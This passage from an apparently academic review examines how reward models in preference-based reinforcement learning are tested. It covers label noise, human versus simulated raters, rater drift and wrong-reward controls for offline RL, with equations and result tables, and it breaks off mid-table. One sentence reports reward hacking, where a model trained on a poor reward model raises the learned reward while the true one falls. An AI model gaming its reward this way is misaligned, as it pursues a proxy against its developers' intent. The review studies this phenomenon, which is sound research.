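Moderate noise sometimes raised the agent's return even though it made the reward model worse, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise acts like label smoothing, a technique that replaces fully confident labels with slightly less confident ones. The reward model would then learn more from pairs that clearly differ and less from nearly identical ones. They did not test this hypothesis.

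Some arithmetic supports this. An error-free comparison doesn't show how much better the winner is, and the cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the two totals apart however similar the clips are. With noisy returns, the error rate depends on the size of the difference. Calculated from the error rate as before, the learned gap at β = 0.1 settles at about 0.6 for the pair that differs by 5% of the range and 4.1 for the pair that differs by 30%. The second pair's true difference is six times as large as the first's, and its learned gap is about seven times as large, so the noise has helped the reward model learn the relative sizes of differences fairly well. This requires enough labels on similar pairs for the error rates to show.

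Flipping the same number of labels at random would help separate the two explanations. Random flips also smooth the labels but carry no information about scale. If they improved the agent just as much, smoothing alone would be enough to explain the improvement.

### Why correlation predicted return poorly

Metz and colleagues found that, across tasks and feedback types, a learned reward's correlation with the true reward was only weakly related to the return of the agent trained on it. In Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the correlation was high but the agents performed well below the experts. In Humanoid, the correlation was lower than in the other tasks, yet some agents came close to expert performance, particularly those trained on demonstrations.

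The Humanoid result is less strange than it looks, because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, build on a known result about potential shaping. Take any bounded function $h$ of the state and define a new reward

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The best policies under $R'$ are exactly the best policies under $R$. Suppose the true reward pays one point when a robot reaches a door, and $h$ is higher the closer the robot is to the door. The new reward also pays for progress along the way. Step by step, the two rewards may correlate weakly, but a robot that maximises either will go to the door. A reward learned by telling expert clips from random ones could differ from the true reward in a similar way, though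 nobody has checked whether this explains Humanoid.

Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC, which removes shaping from both rewards before correlating them. In their own experiments, a low EPIC distance predicted a high return, so part of the mismatch in Metz and colleagues' results may come from using plain correlation. But EPIC doesn't remove all of the mismatch. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on different combinations of feedback in small grid worlds. In one grid, two combinations had almost the same EPIC distance from the true reward, 0.380 and 0.383, but the agents scored 82 and 100 on a scale where 100 is roughly the best possible.

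For Ant, a likelier explanation is that the validation data differ from the new agent's experience. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a learned reward with a small squared error on one policy's data must correlate well with the true reward, but only over the states that policy visits. Metz and colleagues similarly report that their own reward models are reliable only near the recorded clips, and the Ant agents may have left that range during training. The same problem arises with language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' outputs but low accuracy on the trained model's own outputs trained it poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the learned reward rises while the true one falls.

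An agent can also perform poorly with a good reward model. Gleave and colleagues point out that when an agent fails, its return alone doesn't show whether the reward was wrong or the training algorithm failed to maximise it. In Ant, agents trained on the true reward did much better, so the algorithm could learn the task, but the learned reward may have been harder to optimise.

Return can also hide errors in the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and gets a perfect score. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Noisy labels could easily cause a mistake like this, and a test that only trained agents in the original environment would miss it.

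A noise test therefore needs both measurements. Some researchers deliberately use only one. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) judges learned rewards only by how they rank trajectories, because training policies in its environments takes substantial resources and the goal is a reward that matches the user's intent. Ranking is a reasonable measure for that purpose, but it can't show how much return an agent would lose because of noisy labels.

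### Is the noise really equal?

Metz and colleagues intended a given β to disturb every feedback type by a comparable amount. β scales the noise to the range of each quantity, but noise of the same relative size can affect the labels very differently from one type to another.

Demonstrations show this most clearly. At β = 3, a comparison of the best and worst clips is almost random, but a demonstration still wins its comparison against random behaviour every time, because the noise only blurs the recorded states and actions. Metz and colleagues call this a simplification. A real person who demonstrates badly makes poor choices that lead to different states.

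Baur and colleagues simulated that kind of mistake. They made the demonstrator choose actions far more randomly than the reward model assumed, then froze the reward model and trained a policy on it. With demonstrations as the only feedback, the score fell from 80 to 15 in one grid and from 95 to 10 in another. In a third grid it barely moved, from 47 to 43, but it had been low to begin with. In the first two grids, demonstrations lost a larger share of their score than comparisons, ratings or stop signals did under their own noise. So demonstrations were among the less affected types in one study and usually the most affected in the other, largely because "noise" meant different things. (Baur and colleagues also gave the reward model a wrong estimate of the noise level, which makes any noise more harmful.)

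Even if a noise parameter has the same mathematical meaning for every type of feedback, which type is more informative can depend on the parameter's value. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) used a rationality coefficient, which sets how strongly a simulated person favours better options. A demonstration carried more information about the reward than a comparison when both had the same high coefficient, but less when both had the same low one. Someone giving a demonstration chooses among all possible paths, and a careless choice from so many is usually uninformative. A comparison offers only two options, and the experimenter can pick a pair for which even an unreliable answer is useful.

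The results of Metz and colleagues are therefore more convincing on how each feedback type performs as noise increases than on how the six types rank. A fairer ranking would set each type's noise to the error rate of people giving that kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues tried this on a small scale. They gave seven people a known reward function and measured how well their feedback matched it. The participants answered comparisons almost perfectly but did worse at demonstrations, for which the experimenters had deliberately made the controls slippery.

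## How real raters depart from simulated ones

A simulated rater gives the answers implied by the true reward, with some errors added. Real raters may be judging something other than that reward, and their standards can change with what they have already seen. Few papers check how much this matters. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their algorithms with people other than the authors, and only 41% of those that did included non-experts.

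### Eight people rate robot clips

Kharyal and colleagues ran such a test of R4 with eight participants. Seven rated clips of Reacher, in which a robot arm should move its tip to a red target and keep it there, and six rated clips of Hopper. The clips came from all stages of an agent's training. Participants chose their own number of rating classes and could add a lower class if a clip was worse than anything they had seen. They could skip clips they were unsure about. The experimenters then drew 100 of each person's ratings per task at random, fitted five reward models to them and trained an agent on each.

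Participants used between 4 and 12 classes, and used them unevenly, with some classes holding a single clip. They also often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. The table compares the final returns with those from the earlier fixed-feedback experiment on Reacher, which used noise-free simulated ratings.

| Task and ratings | R4 | RbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, simulated | −19.91 | −39.13 |
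| Reacher, human | −27.65 | −44.62 |
| Hopper, human | 1,410 | 724 |

With human ratings, R4's lead is unlikely to be due to chance on either task (p < 0.006). Kharyal and colleagues also plotted R4's learning curves on Reacher for simulated and human ratings. They found only a small gap and concluded that R4 is robust to the variability of human feedback.

That conclusion overstates the results. R4's lead over RbRL on Reacher was 19 points with simulated ratings and 17 with human ones. The two experiments differ in other ways, but they don't show that R4 copes especially well with human error. It seems to make better use of ratings in general. The agents were also not very good. By the true reward, the clips that people rated on Reacher had an average return of −13.27 and a worst return of −45.03, so the R4 agents did worse than the average clip and the RbRL agents did about as badly as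 the worst one.

It is also unclear how much of the variation in the ratings was error. Kharyal and colleagues treat it partly as noise that R4 withstands and partly as evidence of preferences that the true reward misses. Asking the same person to rate the same clip twice would help distinguish the two, since ratings that reflect a real preference should mostly stay the same.

The uneven classes matter especially for R4, because each of its draws contains one trajectory per class. A clip that is alone in its class appears in every draw, while a clip in a class of 40 appears in one draw out of 40. If a participant mistakenly puts a clip in the top class and it is the only one there, that mistake counts far more than an error in a crowded class. The simulated noise test used classes of equal size, so it could not show this effect.

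### When most labels contradict the true reward

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, compared human preference labels with the true reward on two datasets from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated human-like hand. In both datasets, the hand has to turn a pen to a target position. The labels contradicted the true reward 60% of the time in pen-human, which contains human demonstrations, and 55% of the time in pen-cloned, which contains the behaviour of a policy trained by imitation.

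A simulated rater can be set to flip 60% of its answers, but this would be a strange model of someone who tries to follow the true reward and sometimes makes mistakes. Even a rater who ignored the clips and guessed would contradict the reward only half the time. To do worse than guessing, a rater has to favor something in the clips that tends to go with lower reward.

Suppose the rater judges by some other criterion, which picks the same clip as the true reward for a share $a$ of the pairs, and also slips at random with probability ε. Then

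$$P(\text{contradiction}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - a\right)$$

When the slip rate ε is below one half, contradictions exceed 50% only if $a$, the share of pairs on which the rater's criterion and the true reward agree, is also below one half. With 10% slips, for example, a contradiction rate of 60% means that $a$ is 37.5%.

However, each dataset has only 100 labels, according to *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An et al., 2023), so the standard error is about 5 percentage points. The pen-cloned figure is one standard error above 50%, and the pen-human figure is two. If the raters had labeled at random, the two datasets together would have at least 115 contradictions in 200 labels about 2% of the time. The evidence that these raters did worse than chance is therefore modest, but it is much clearer that their labels don't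 look like those of a simulated rater who is right 80% or 90% of the time.

The 60% may include neutral answers. The labels come from *Preference Transformer* (Kim et al., 2023), which let raters call two clips equally good. If neutral answers count as contradictions, 50 neutral answers and 10 wrong ones out of 100 would also give 60%.

Yang and colleagues interpret the contradictions as noise. To test its effect, they flipped an increasing share of the simulated labels on four Quadruped tasks, in which a four-legged robot has to stand, walk, run or jump. Their method, FB-PbRL, learns a general representation of the environment from recordings without rewards, then uses preferences to pick out the task. Its average return was 847 with clean labels. With 20% of labels flipped, it still beat the best competing method, which averaged 631. As the share approached 50%, the returns of both FB-PbRL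 and a competing method, DPPO, dropped and the gap between them shrank. Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation that label quality is the main limit on their method's performance on Adroit.

I.i.d. flips are a poor model of these human labels, though. Flipping 50% of labels at random removes all information about the task, whereas a rater who consistently judges something else still provides information. FB-PbRL scored 70.2 on pen-human and 89.0 on pen-cloned, compared with 76.3 and 75.1 for DPPO. The raters may have judged something useful that the true reward doesn't measure. Or the labels may have hardly mattered, because the recordings contain competent behaviour and Yang and colleagues added a term for the pen tasks that pulls the policy towards the recorded actions. Training on shuffled labels would show which explanation is right.

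Kim and colleagues give a clear example of people judging by different criteria from a simulated rater. In a maze task, the simulated rater prefers the clip in which a four-legged "ant" robot is closer to the goal. A human prefers the other clip because the first ant is lying on its back. The human was following the instructions, which told raters to mark down an ant that had fallen over, even if it was closer to the goal. The authors did the rating themselves because they wanted labels from people familiar with robotics and expected crowd workers to be noisier.

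The choice of rater also affected which method looked best. Kim and colleagues used recordings of a walking robot and a hopping robot to compare a standard reward model with two that use a clip's history, one built on a recurrent network and one on a transformer.

| Reward model | Simulated labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| Recurrent | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Transformer | 80.1 | 83.7 |

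The scores are averages on a scale where 100 is expert performance. The recurrent model scored highest with simulated labels, while the transformer scored highest with human labels. Most of the difference comes from the hopping robot, where scores often varied by 30 points or more between runs, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, a method chosen using simulated labels may not be the best one with human labels.

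### A crowd against a simulated rater

The comparisons above use fixed feedback. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compares human and simulated raters during online training. The researchers taught a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. After every 20,000 steps of training, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Participants could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not tell. The simulated rater always preferred the clip with the higher true return. Each agent received ten rounds of 100 labelled pairs, then trained without new labels from step 190,000 to step 500,000.

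All the agents were identical before the first round, so the crowd and the simulated rater judged the same clips in that round, and their labels can be compared directly. In the table, a score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward for the same number of steps.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching labels, first round | 71% | 75% | 58% |
| Score after first round, crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
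| Score after first round, simulated | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0–190,000, crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Steps 0–190,000, simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000–500,000, crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Steps 190,000–500,000, simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The crowd and the simulated rater disagreed on 42% of the labels for running, but these mismatches were not necessarily errors by the crowd. After the first round, agents trained on the crowd's labels did slightly better on all three tasks than agents trained on the simulated rater's. Part of the mismatch comes from ties, which the crowd often gave and the simulated rater never did. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the ties helped. At that stage the walker mostly flails, and a rater who always picks a winner makes the reward model learn from differences that hardly matter.

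The agents trained on the crowd's labels later lost their early lead. They performed about as well as those trained on the simulated rater's labels until the last round of feedback, then fell behind, most of all at standing. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people are less able to guide an agent once its behaviour is close to the target. The label data only partly support this. In the last two rounds, the crowd's labels matched the simulated rater's less often for walking but slightly more often for standing, where the gap in returns was largest.

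The gap is also hard to attribute to careless individuals. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they all agree, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. A majority vote among 50 people also removes most individual mistakes, though it keeps any bias they share. The experiment doesn't show that a shared bias caused the gap, because each agent produced its own clips after the first round, so the late gap combines the effects of different labels and different clips.

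Keeping only the pairs people agreed on did not reliably help. Metcalf and colleagues compared agents trained on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement with agents trained on 100 random pairs. The random pairs gave better results for standing (0.66 against 0.55) and walking (0.87 against 0.56), but slightly worse results for running. Obvious pairs are probably less informative, since the reward model needs close pairs to learn finer distinctions.

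Letting raters skip pairs has a similar effect. In the first round, Metcalf and colleagues discarded 27 of the 200 pairs because most people could not tell which clip was better. Random label flips keep every pair in the dataset, whereas skipping removes some of the hardest ones. The remaining labels look cleaner, but the reward model learns less about the behaviour that people found hard to judge.

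Real and simulated raters may give similar results on easy tasks. Muslimani and Taylor had 12 people train an agent to swing up a pole on a cart, using 48 comparisons per run. The method they were testing performed about as well with these people as with a simulated rater.

### Standards that change as the agent improves

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues directly tested whether people's feedback on an action depends on the agent's earlier behavior. Online participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells, giving feedback from −50 to 50 after each step. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third, it took the same acceptable but roundabout path for every group.

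The first step of the third episode was therefore identical for everyone. Participants who had seen a bad dog gave it +9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 from those who had seen an acceptable dog and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one. Individual answers varied widely, but the first group differed clearly from the other two (p < 0.01).

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage function,

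$$A^\pi(s, a) = Q^\pi(s, a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy π, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if it follows π from $s$ onward. The difference is positive if the action is better than what the agent usually does. As the agent improves, the difference for the same action can change from positive to negative. The earlier positive feedback and the later negative feedback are both reasonable as comments on the agent's progress, but a reward model trained on them as ratings of the action itself receives contradictory labels.

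Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, also observed that trainers gave less feedback as an agent improved, and almost none once it behaved correctly. Tiredness could explain some of this decline, but not why feedback reversed sign in the dog experiment, where the groups differed only in the dog's earlier behaviour.

Comparisons reduce the problem of drifting standards, because the rater applies the same standard to both clips. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) applied this idea to recorded feedback from 50 people who had scored agents in three video games while the agents trained. Similar behaviour often received quite different scores. Ji and Chen turned the scores into comparisons, but only between clips from the same five seconds or so, and treated small differences as ties. When the feedback was high-quality, reward models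 trained on these comparisons led to better agents than models trained to predict the raw scores. This fits with drifting standards, although the plots of similar behaviour with different scores would look much the same if people were inconsistent from moment to moment.

Comparisons don't remove all drift, because people can also change what they look for. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affected their preferences in a study. Those beliefs are likely to change while someone watches an agent learn. One way to detect drift is to repeat a fixed type of comparison. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries in most batches of labels. If the share of people preferring one source changed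 over time, this was a sign that the raters had changed.

A simulated rater could imitate some of this. In R4's online runs, for example, the rating classes become coarser as the agent improves, which Kharyal and colleagues liken to "response shift", people's tendency to adjust their standards over time. But this changes only the scale the simulated rater uses, and its underlying ranking of the clips stays the same.

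A fixed dataset from real people can capture more. It shows personal scales if it records who gave each rating, and skipping if it keeps the skipped clips. It also contains any bias the raters share, although finding that bias requires an outside standard. Whether it captures drift depends on how the clips are presented. The virtual dog followed a script instead of learning from its trainers, yet their standards depended on its past behaviour, so showing recorded clips in the order an agent produced them could bring out the same reaction. Random order would hide it, and a practice session with the full range of behaviour, like the one in the R4 study, probably steadies people's standards further. Only online feedback can show how an agent trained on the shifted labels behaves, and how that new behaviour shifts the rater's standards again.

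## Wrong rewards in offline reinforcement learning

Many offline reinforcement learning algorithms produce good policies even when every reward in the dataset is wrong. So when a policy learns from recordings, rather than by acting as R4's agents did, a method can seem robust to label noise even though its reward model contributes nothing.

Researchers can detect this with a wrong-reward control. They train the same algorithm on the same dataset with zero, random or negated rewards and measure how much its return drops.

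### Zero rewards on standard datasets

Shin and colleagues ran such a control on 17 datasets from D4RL, a widely used collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning. They replaced every reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and compared the resulting policies with those trained on the true rewards. The table gives some of the true returns for the algorithm advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three runs. "Medium" recordings come from a half-trained policy, and "medium-replay" recordings contain what an agent did while training to that level.

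| Dataset | True rewards | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Traffic merging, random | 160 | 85 | 86 |
| Maze, medium size | 135 | 31 | 35 |

In Hopper, the average reward gave slightly better policies than the true rewards. In the maze, where a ball has to roll to a fixed target, both replacements did worse than a random policy, which scored 45. The maze recordings show the ball travelling to many random places, so they don't distinguish the target from other places.

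AWR trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, and gives each action the weight

$$w = \exp\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $R$ is the return that followed the action in the recording, $V(s)$ is the return to expect from that state, and β is a constant. If all rewards are zero, $R$ and $V(s)$ are zero too, and every action gets a weight of 1. Shin and colleagues point out that AWR then becomes behavioural cloning, which simply imitates the recordings. That is enough if the recordings show competent behaviour.

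Even a constant reward can carry some information. If it is positive, AWR gives more weight to actions followed by a long recording than to those followed by a short one. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so AWR learns to favour staying upright. This probably explains why using the average reward beat using zero reward on all five Hopper datasets but on only three of the five HalfCheetah datasets, where every episode has the same length.

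Datasets like these are poor tests of which reward-learning method is better. Shin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which clips to label. They scored each on a scale where 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return with true rewards. On the medium HalfCheetah recordings, the five scored between 94 and 103, and training with all rewards set to zero would score about 95 without any labels. On the medium-sized maze, however, the five scored between 44 and 86, and zero rewards would score −11.

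For their main experiments, they kept only datasets that lost at least 20% without an informative reward. They calculated this loss by taking the gap between the true-reward score and the best uninformative score (counting the random policy), then dividing it by the gap between the true-reward score and the worst uninformative score. Five of the 17 datasets qualified, including HalfCheetah with random recordings, which scored exactly 20.0%.

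A small loss in score can also mean that the algorithm learned little even with the true rewards, so its score had little room to fall. AWR reached 4,096 on HalfCheetah's medium recordings but only 468 on the expert ones, which should have been better training data.

### Pessimism and the survival instinct

Imitation can explain why zero rewards do little harm, but not how a policy trained on negated rewards can do far better than its data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found many policies that did this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They tested five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 from Meta-World, a benchmark with robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. Their wrong rewards were zero, a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, and the negative of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 agents across all their experiments.

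Li and colleagues' explanation starts from pessimism, which means assuming the worst about states and actions that are missing from the data. Many modern offline algorithms are pessimistic because they can't try an unfamiliar action to see what happens, so nothing corrects them if they overestimate it. They show that this pessimism gives the agent what they call a survival instinct, an incentive to stay in situations that the data cover. The incentive applies to the whole episode, so the agent also avoids familiar actions that lead to unfamiliar situations later.

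Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world where the true reward is +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. A recording ends when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay on it indefinitely. They trained a pessimistic algorithm on these recordings with each of the three wrong rewards, and it learned to reach the key each time, while behavioural cloning failed on the same data.

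A simplified calculation shows why even negated rewards work. Suppose 20 steps remain, and the algorithm assigns a reward of −1 to every step on which it has no data. Touching the lava now earns 1 point, but the recordings stop there, so the other 19 steps count as −19 and the total is −18. Touching the key loses 1 point, but the agent can then stay there without losing more, for a total of −1. The agent goes to the key because the recordings continue there.

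This works only because the good recordings in the grid world are also the long ones, a pattern that Li and colleagues call length bias. Length bias is common in practice because people stop a robot that is about to break something, and simulators end an episode when a robot falls.

The general result concerns the problem that a pessimistic algorithm approximately solves:

$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0$$

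Here $V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}$ is the expected discounted return of policy π under the dataset's reward $\tilde r$, which may be wrong. $V^{\pi}_{c}$ is the same quantity for a cost $c$ that equals 1 for any state-action pair missing from the data and 0 otherwise. Since the cost is never negative, the constraint means that the policy must never visit a missing pair. A wrong reward can then affect only which of the remaining policies the algorithm chooses, so the reward hardly matters if they are all good.

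Li and colleagues call such data positively biased, and call offline reinforcement learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data have this bias. Their proof assumes that the data include everything the best policy would do and that the algorithm is pessimistic enough.

### Hopper against HalfCheetah

The following scores are for ATAC, one of the study's two provably pessimistic algorithms. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

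| Dataset | True | Zero | Random | Negated | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 53.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 | 26.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 67.9 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 92.9 |

On Hopper's medium recordings, agents trained with each of the wrong rewards did better than agents trained with the true one. These recordings last 457 steps on average, out of a possible 1,000, and their return rises almost in proportion to their length. Agents trained with ATAC stayed upright for 808 steps with true rewards and for at least 997 with each of the wrong ones. If a noise test on this dataset flipped every preference label, the reward model would learn something like the negated reward, and the agent would probably do as well as before.

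HalfCheetah's data have no length bias. The medium-expert recordings mix mediocre and excellent running, and an agent can stay within the data by doing either. Without the right reward, ATAC scored below the recordings' average of 64.4. The expert recordings show only excellent running, so an agent that stays within them runs well under any reward.

The reward therefore matters more when the data are more diverse. Hopper's medium-replay recordings come from many different policies. Training ATAC on them instead of the medium recordings raised its score from 84.8 to 101.5 with true rewards, but lowered it from 91.5 to 48.1 with negated rewards. Li and colleagues conclude that a more diverse dataset can do harm when no good reward is available, contrary to the usual advice to collect the most varied data possible.

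Their wrong-reward agents did get some help from the true reward. For four of the five algorithms, Li and colleagues tuned the pessimism settings separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, using the true return to pick the best. Someone without the correct reward could not do this. In the wrong-reward runs on Hopper and Walker2d, they also hinted at the task by deleting the steps on which the robot fell, so that falling meant leaving the data.

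Deleting the falls made little difference to ATAC. With true rewards, its score on Hopper's medium recordings rose from 84.8 to 88.1. On Walker2d's medium recordings, the deletion cut the score of CQL, another popular algorithm, from 81.4 to 2.1 with true rewards. The deletion alone could therefore have caused CQL's scores of between 1 and 15 with wrong rewards, so they aren't strong evidence that CQL needs the right reward there.

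Whether a dataset passes a wrong-reward control can therefore depend on the algorithm. AWR lost only 11% on HalfCheetah's medium-expert dataset by the measure of Shin and colleagues, who classed the dataset as unsuitable for testing reward learning. ATAC lost about half its score on the dataset of the same name. Researchers who rely on such a control need to run it with the same algorithm as the noise test.

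### Estimating the bias in a dataset

Li and colleagues turn the wrong-reward control into a single number for how far the data alone lead to good behaviour:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\left(\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\ 0\right)}$$

$\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other three terms are the true returns of agents trained on the three wrong rewards. If the best possible return is 100 and the worst of the three agents reaches 80, the result is 100/(100 − 80), or 5. If the worst agent reaches only 20, the result is 100/(100 − 20), or 1.25. If the worst agent matches the best possible return, the denominator is zero and the result is infinite.

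With the expert's score of 100 as the best return, the formula gives ATAC 11.8 on Hopper's medium recordings and 1.7 on HalfCheetah's medium-expert recordings. The formula uses the worst of the three agents, so a high value is good evidence that the reward hardly matters.

A low estimate is harder to interpret. On HalfCheetah's random recordings, ATAC scored 2.2 with each of the wrong rewards, which gives an estimate of 1.02, close to the minimum for non-negative scores. But it also scored 2.2 with the true reward, because the recordings were too poor for it to learn anything useful. A noise test on them would again find no loss.

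The estimate compares the wrong-reward agents with the best possible return, which is sensible for measuring bias in the data. For a noise test, it is more useful to compare them with the same algorithm trained on the true reward, because that gap is roughly how much noisy labels can lower the score. On HalfCheetah's medium dataset, ATAC scored 51.2 with true rewards and 41.4 with negated ones. Even terrible labels would probably lower its score by only about 10 points, a drop that readers of a graph could easily mistake for robustness.

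### Datasets that need the right reward

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, responded by collecting new datasets and screening them with all three wrong rewards. Most of the recordings come from agents learning Meta-World tasks, and they stopped collecting when the agents succeeded about half the time. They then trained policies with IQL, a common offline algorithm. The table shows success rates for four of their eight Meta-World tasks.

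| Task | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever-pull | 98.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Box-close | 93.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Button-press | 88.3% | 12.1% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Sweep-into | 78.8% | 24.7% | 23.4% | 0.1% |

Whether the reward matters depends on the dataset as well as the task. In the study by Li and colleagues, IQL closed the box in 58% of attempts when trained with true rewards and 54% when trained with zero rewards. Their recordings came from a scripted policy that could do the task, with random noise added to most of them, and they marked each success as the end of an episode. They note that Meta-World data without these markers generally have no positive bias, because successes and failures all last 500 steps.

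Choi and colleagues used their screened data to test how well their method, LiRE, withstands wrong labels. LiRE finds each new clip's place in a ranked list by asking the rater to compare it with clips already in the list, then trains the reward model on all the pairs the list implies. With 500 answers, the lists supplied about 11 pairs per answer. This could in principle spread mistakes, since a misplaced clip produces many wrong pairs.

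They flipped between 0% and 30% of the labels and compared LiRE with a method that learns from separate pairs, using the same formula to turn rewards into preferences. LiRE's success rate fell less as more labels were flipped. On lever-pull, LiRE with 30% of labels flipped did better than the simpler method with none flipped, which succeeded about 70% of the time. Training with all rewards set to zero gave a success rate of only 1.3% on this task, so LiRE's reward model must have learned something useful from the noisy labels. The same result on Hopper's medium dataset would have been weak evidence of that.

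Passing the screen doesn't guarantee an informative noise test. A standard reward model trained on 500 correct labels reached 24.8% on sweep-into, almost the same as zero rewards. Adding noise to its labels would hardly lower the score, because the correct labels had not raised it. A noise test needs both the true reward and the reward learned from clean labels to score clearly higher than zero rewards.

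A noise sweep can provide part of this check if it extends to flipping half of the labels at random, because the agent's score at that point shows what the recordings contribute on their own. Returns in the Quadruped sweep drop near that point, which suggests that the labels mattered there. The sweep by Choi and colleagues stops at 30%, but their zero-reward runs give a similar baseline.

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) reused these datasets because IQL could not learn the tasks from wrong rewards. Its method, APPO, trains a policy against a deliberately unfavourable estimate of the policy's value, which is another form of pessimism. The simulated rater made no errors in the main comparison, so those results concern learning from correct labels.

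Kang and Oh used the same reward model for APPO and for a baseline that trains its policy with IQL. With 500 labels, APPO succeeded in 64% of attempts at pressing a button behind a wall, and the baseline in 0.3%. On the sweep task, APPO succeeded in 27% of attempts and the baseline in 87%. So even on screened data, a policy's success depends heavily on how the algorithm uses the learned reward. A noise test that changes both the reward model and the offline algorithm can't show which change made the difference.

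The original screen also used only IQL. In Li and colleagues' experiments, ATAC often did better than IQL when the rewards were wrong, and APPO builds on ideas similar to ATAC's. Running APPO with zero rewards would show how much of its 64% comes from the labels.

### What the robustness is good for

Someone who wants a working robot may not care whether its good behaviour comes from the reward model or the recordings. If a company has plenty of recordings of safe, competent behaviour, a pessimistic algorithm can protect it from some labelling mistakes. An agent that learns by acting would not have this protection, because it can leave the recorded behaviour whenever a wrong reward favours doing so.

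Li and colleagues tested a related use on 16 datasets from a safety benchmark. They removed every step that incurred a safety cost and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest, using the task's own rewards. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 datasets, while the best specialised safety algorithm for each dataset did so on 7. ATAC far exceeded the limit on all four tasks that involve moving in a circle. They used three runs per dataset and call the results preliminary.

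The same mechanism can also harm the user. If the recordings favour bad behaviour, a pessimistic agent may keep to it even when the reward is correct. Li and colleagues give the example of social biases in recorded data, which new reward labels can't easily correct. An engineer who has the clips relabelled after finding mistakes by the raters might see little change in the policy.

This robustness is not evidence that the reward model is accurate. If the company later used the same reward model to train an agent that learns by acting, or to teach a new task from more varied recordings, errors that the old data had hidden could start to matter.

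Another way to check whether the labels matter is to teach opposite tasks from the same recordings. Shin and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions with a pole hinged to a cart, then used preferences to train one policy to spin the pole clockwise and another anticlockwise. In the recordings, the pole spun each way for about 70 of every 200 steps. The trained policies spun it in the requested direction for 128 and 190 steps. Both policies learned from the same data, so staying within the data can't explain why they spun the pole in opposite directions. Adding wrong labels to such a pair of tasks would show how much noise makes the two policies behave alike.

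## Fixed against continuing queries in the 2017 human-preferences study

An agent that learns by acting can reach situations that no rater has judged. Christiano and colleagues tested how much this matters with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributed. Their method normally collects comparisons throughout training, but here they collected them all at the start. The agents did badly, even though every label was correct.

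### The ablation

The tasks were simulated robots and Atari video games.

| | Robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
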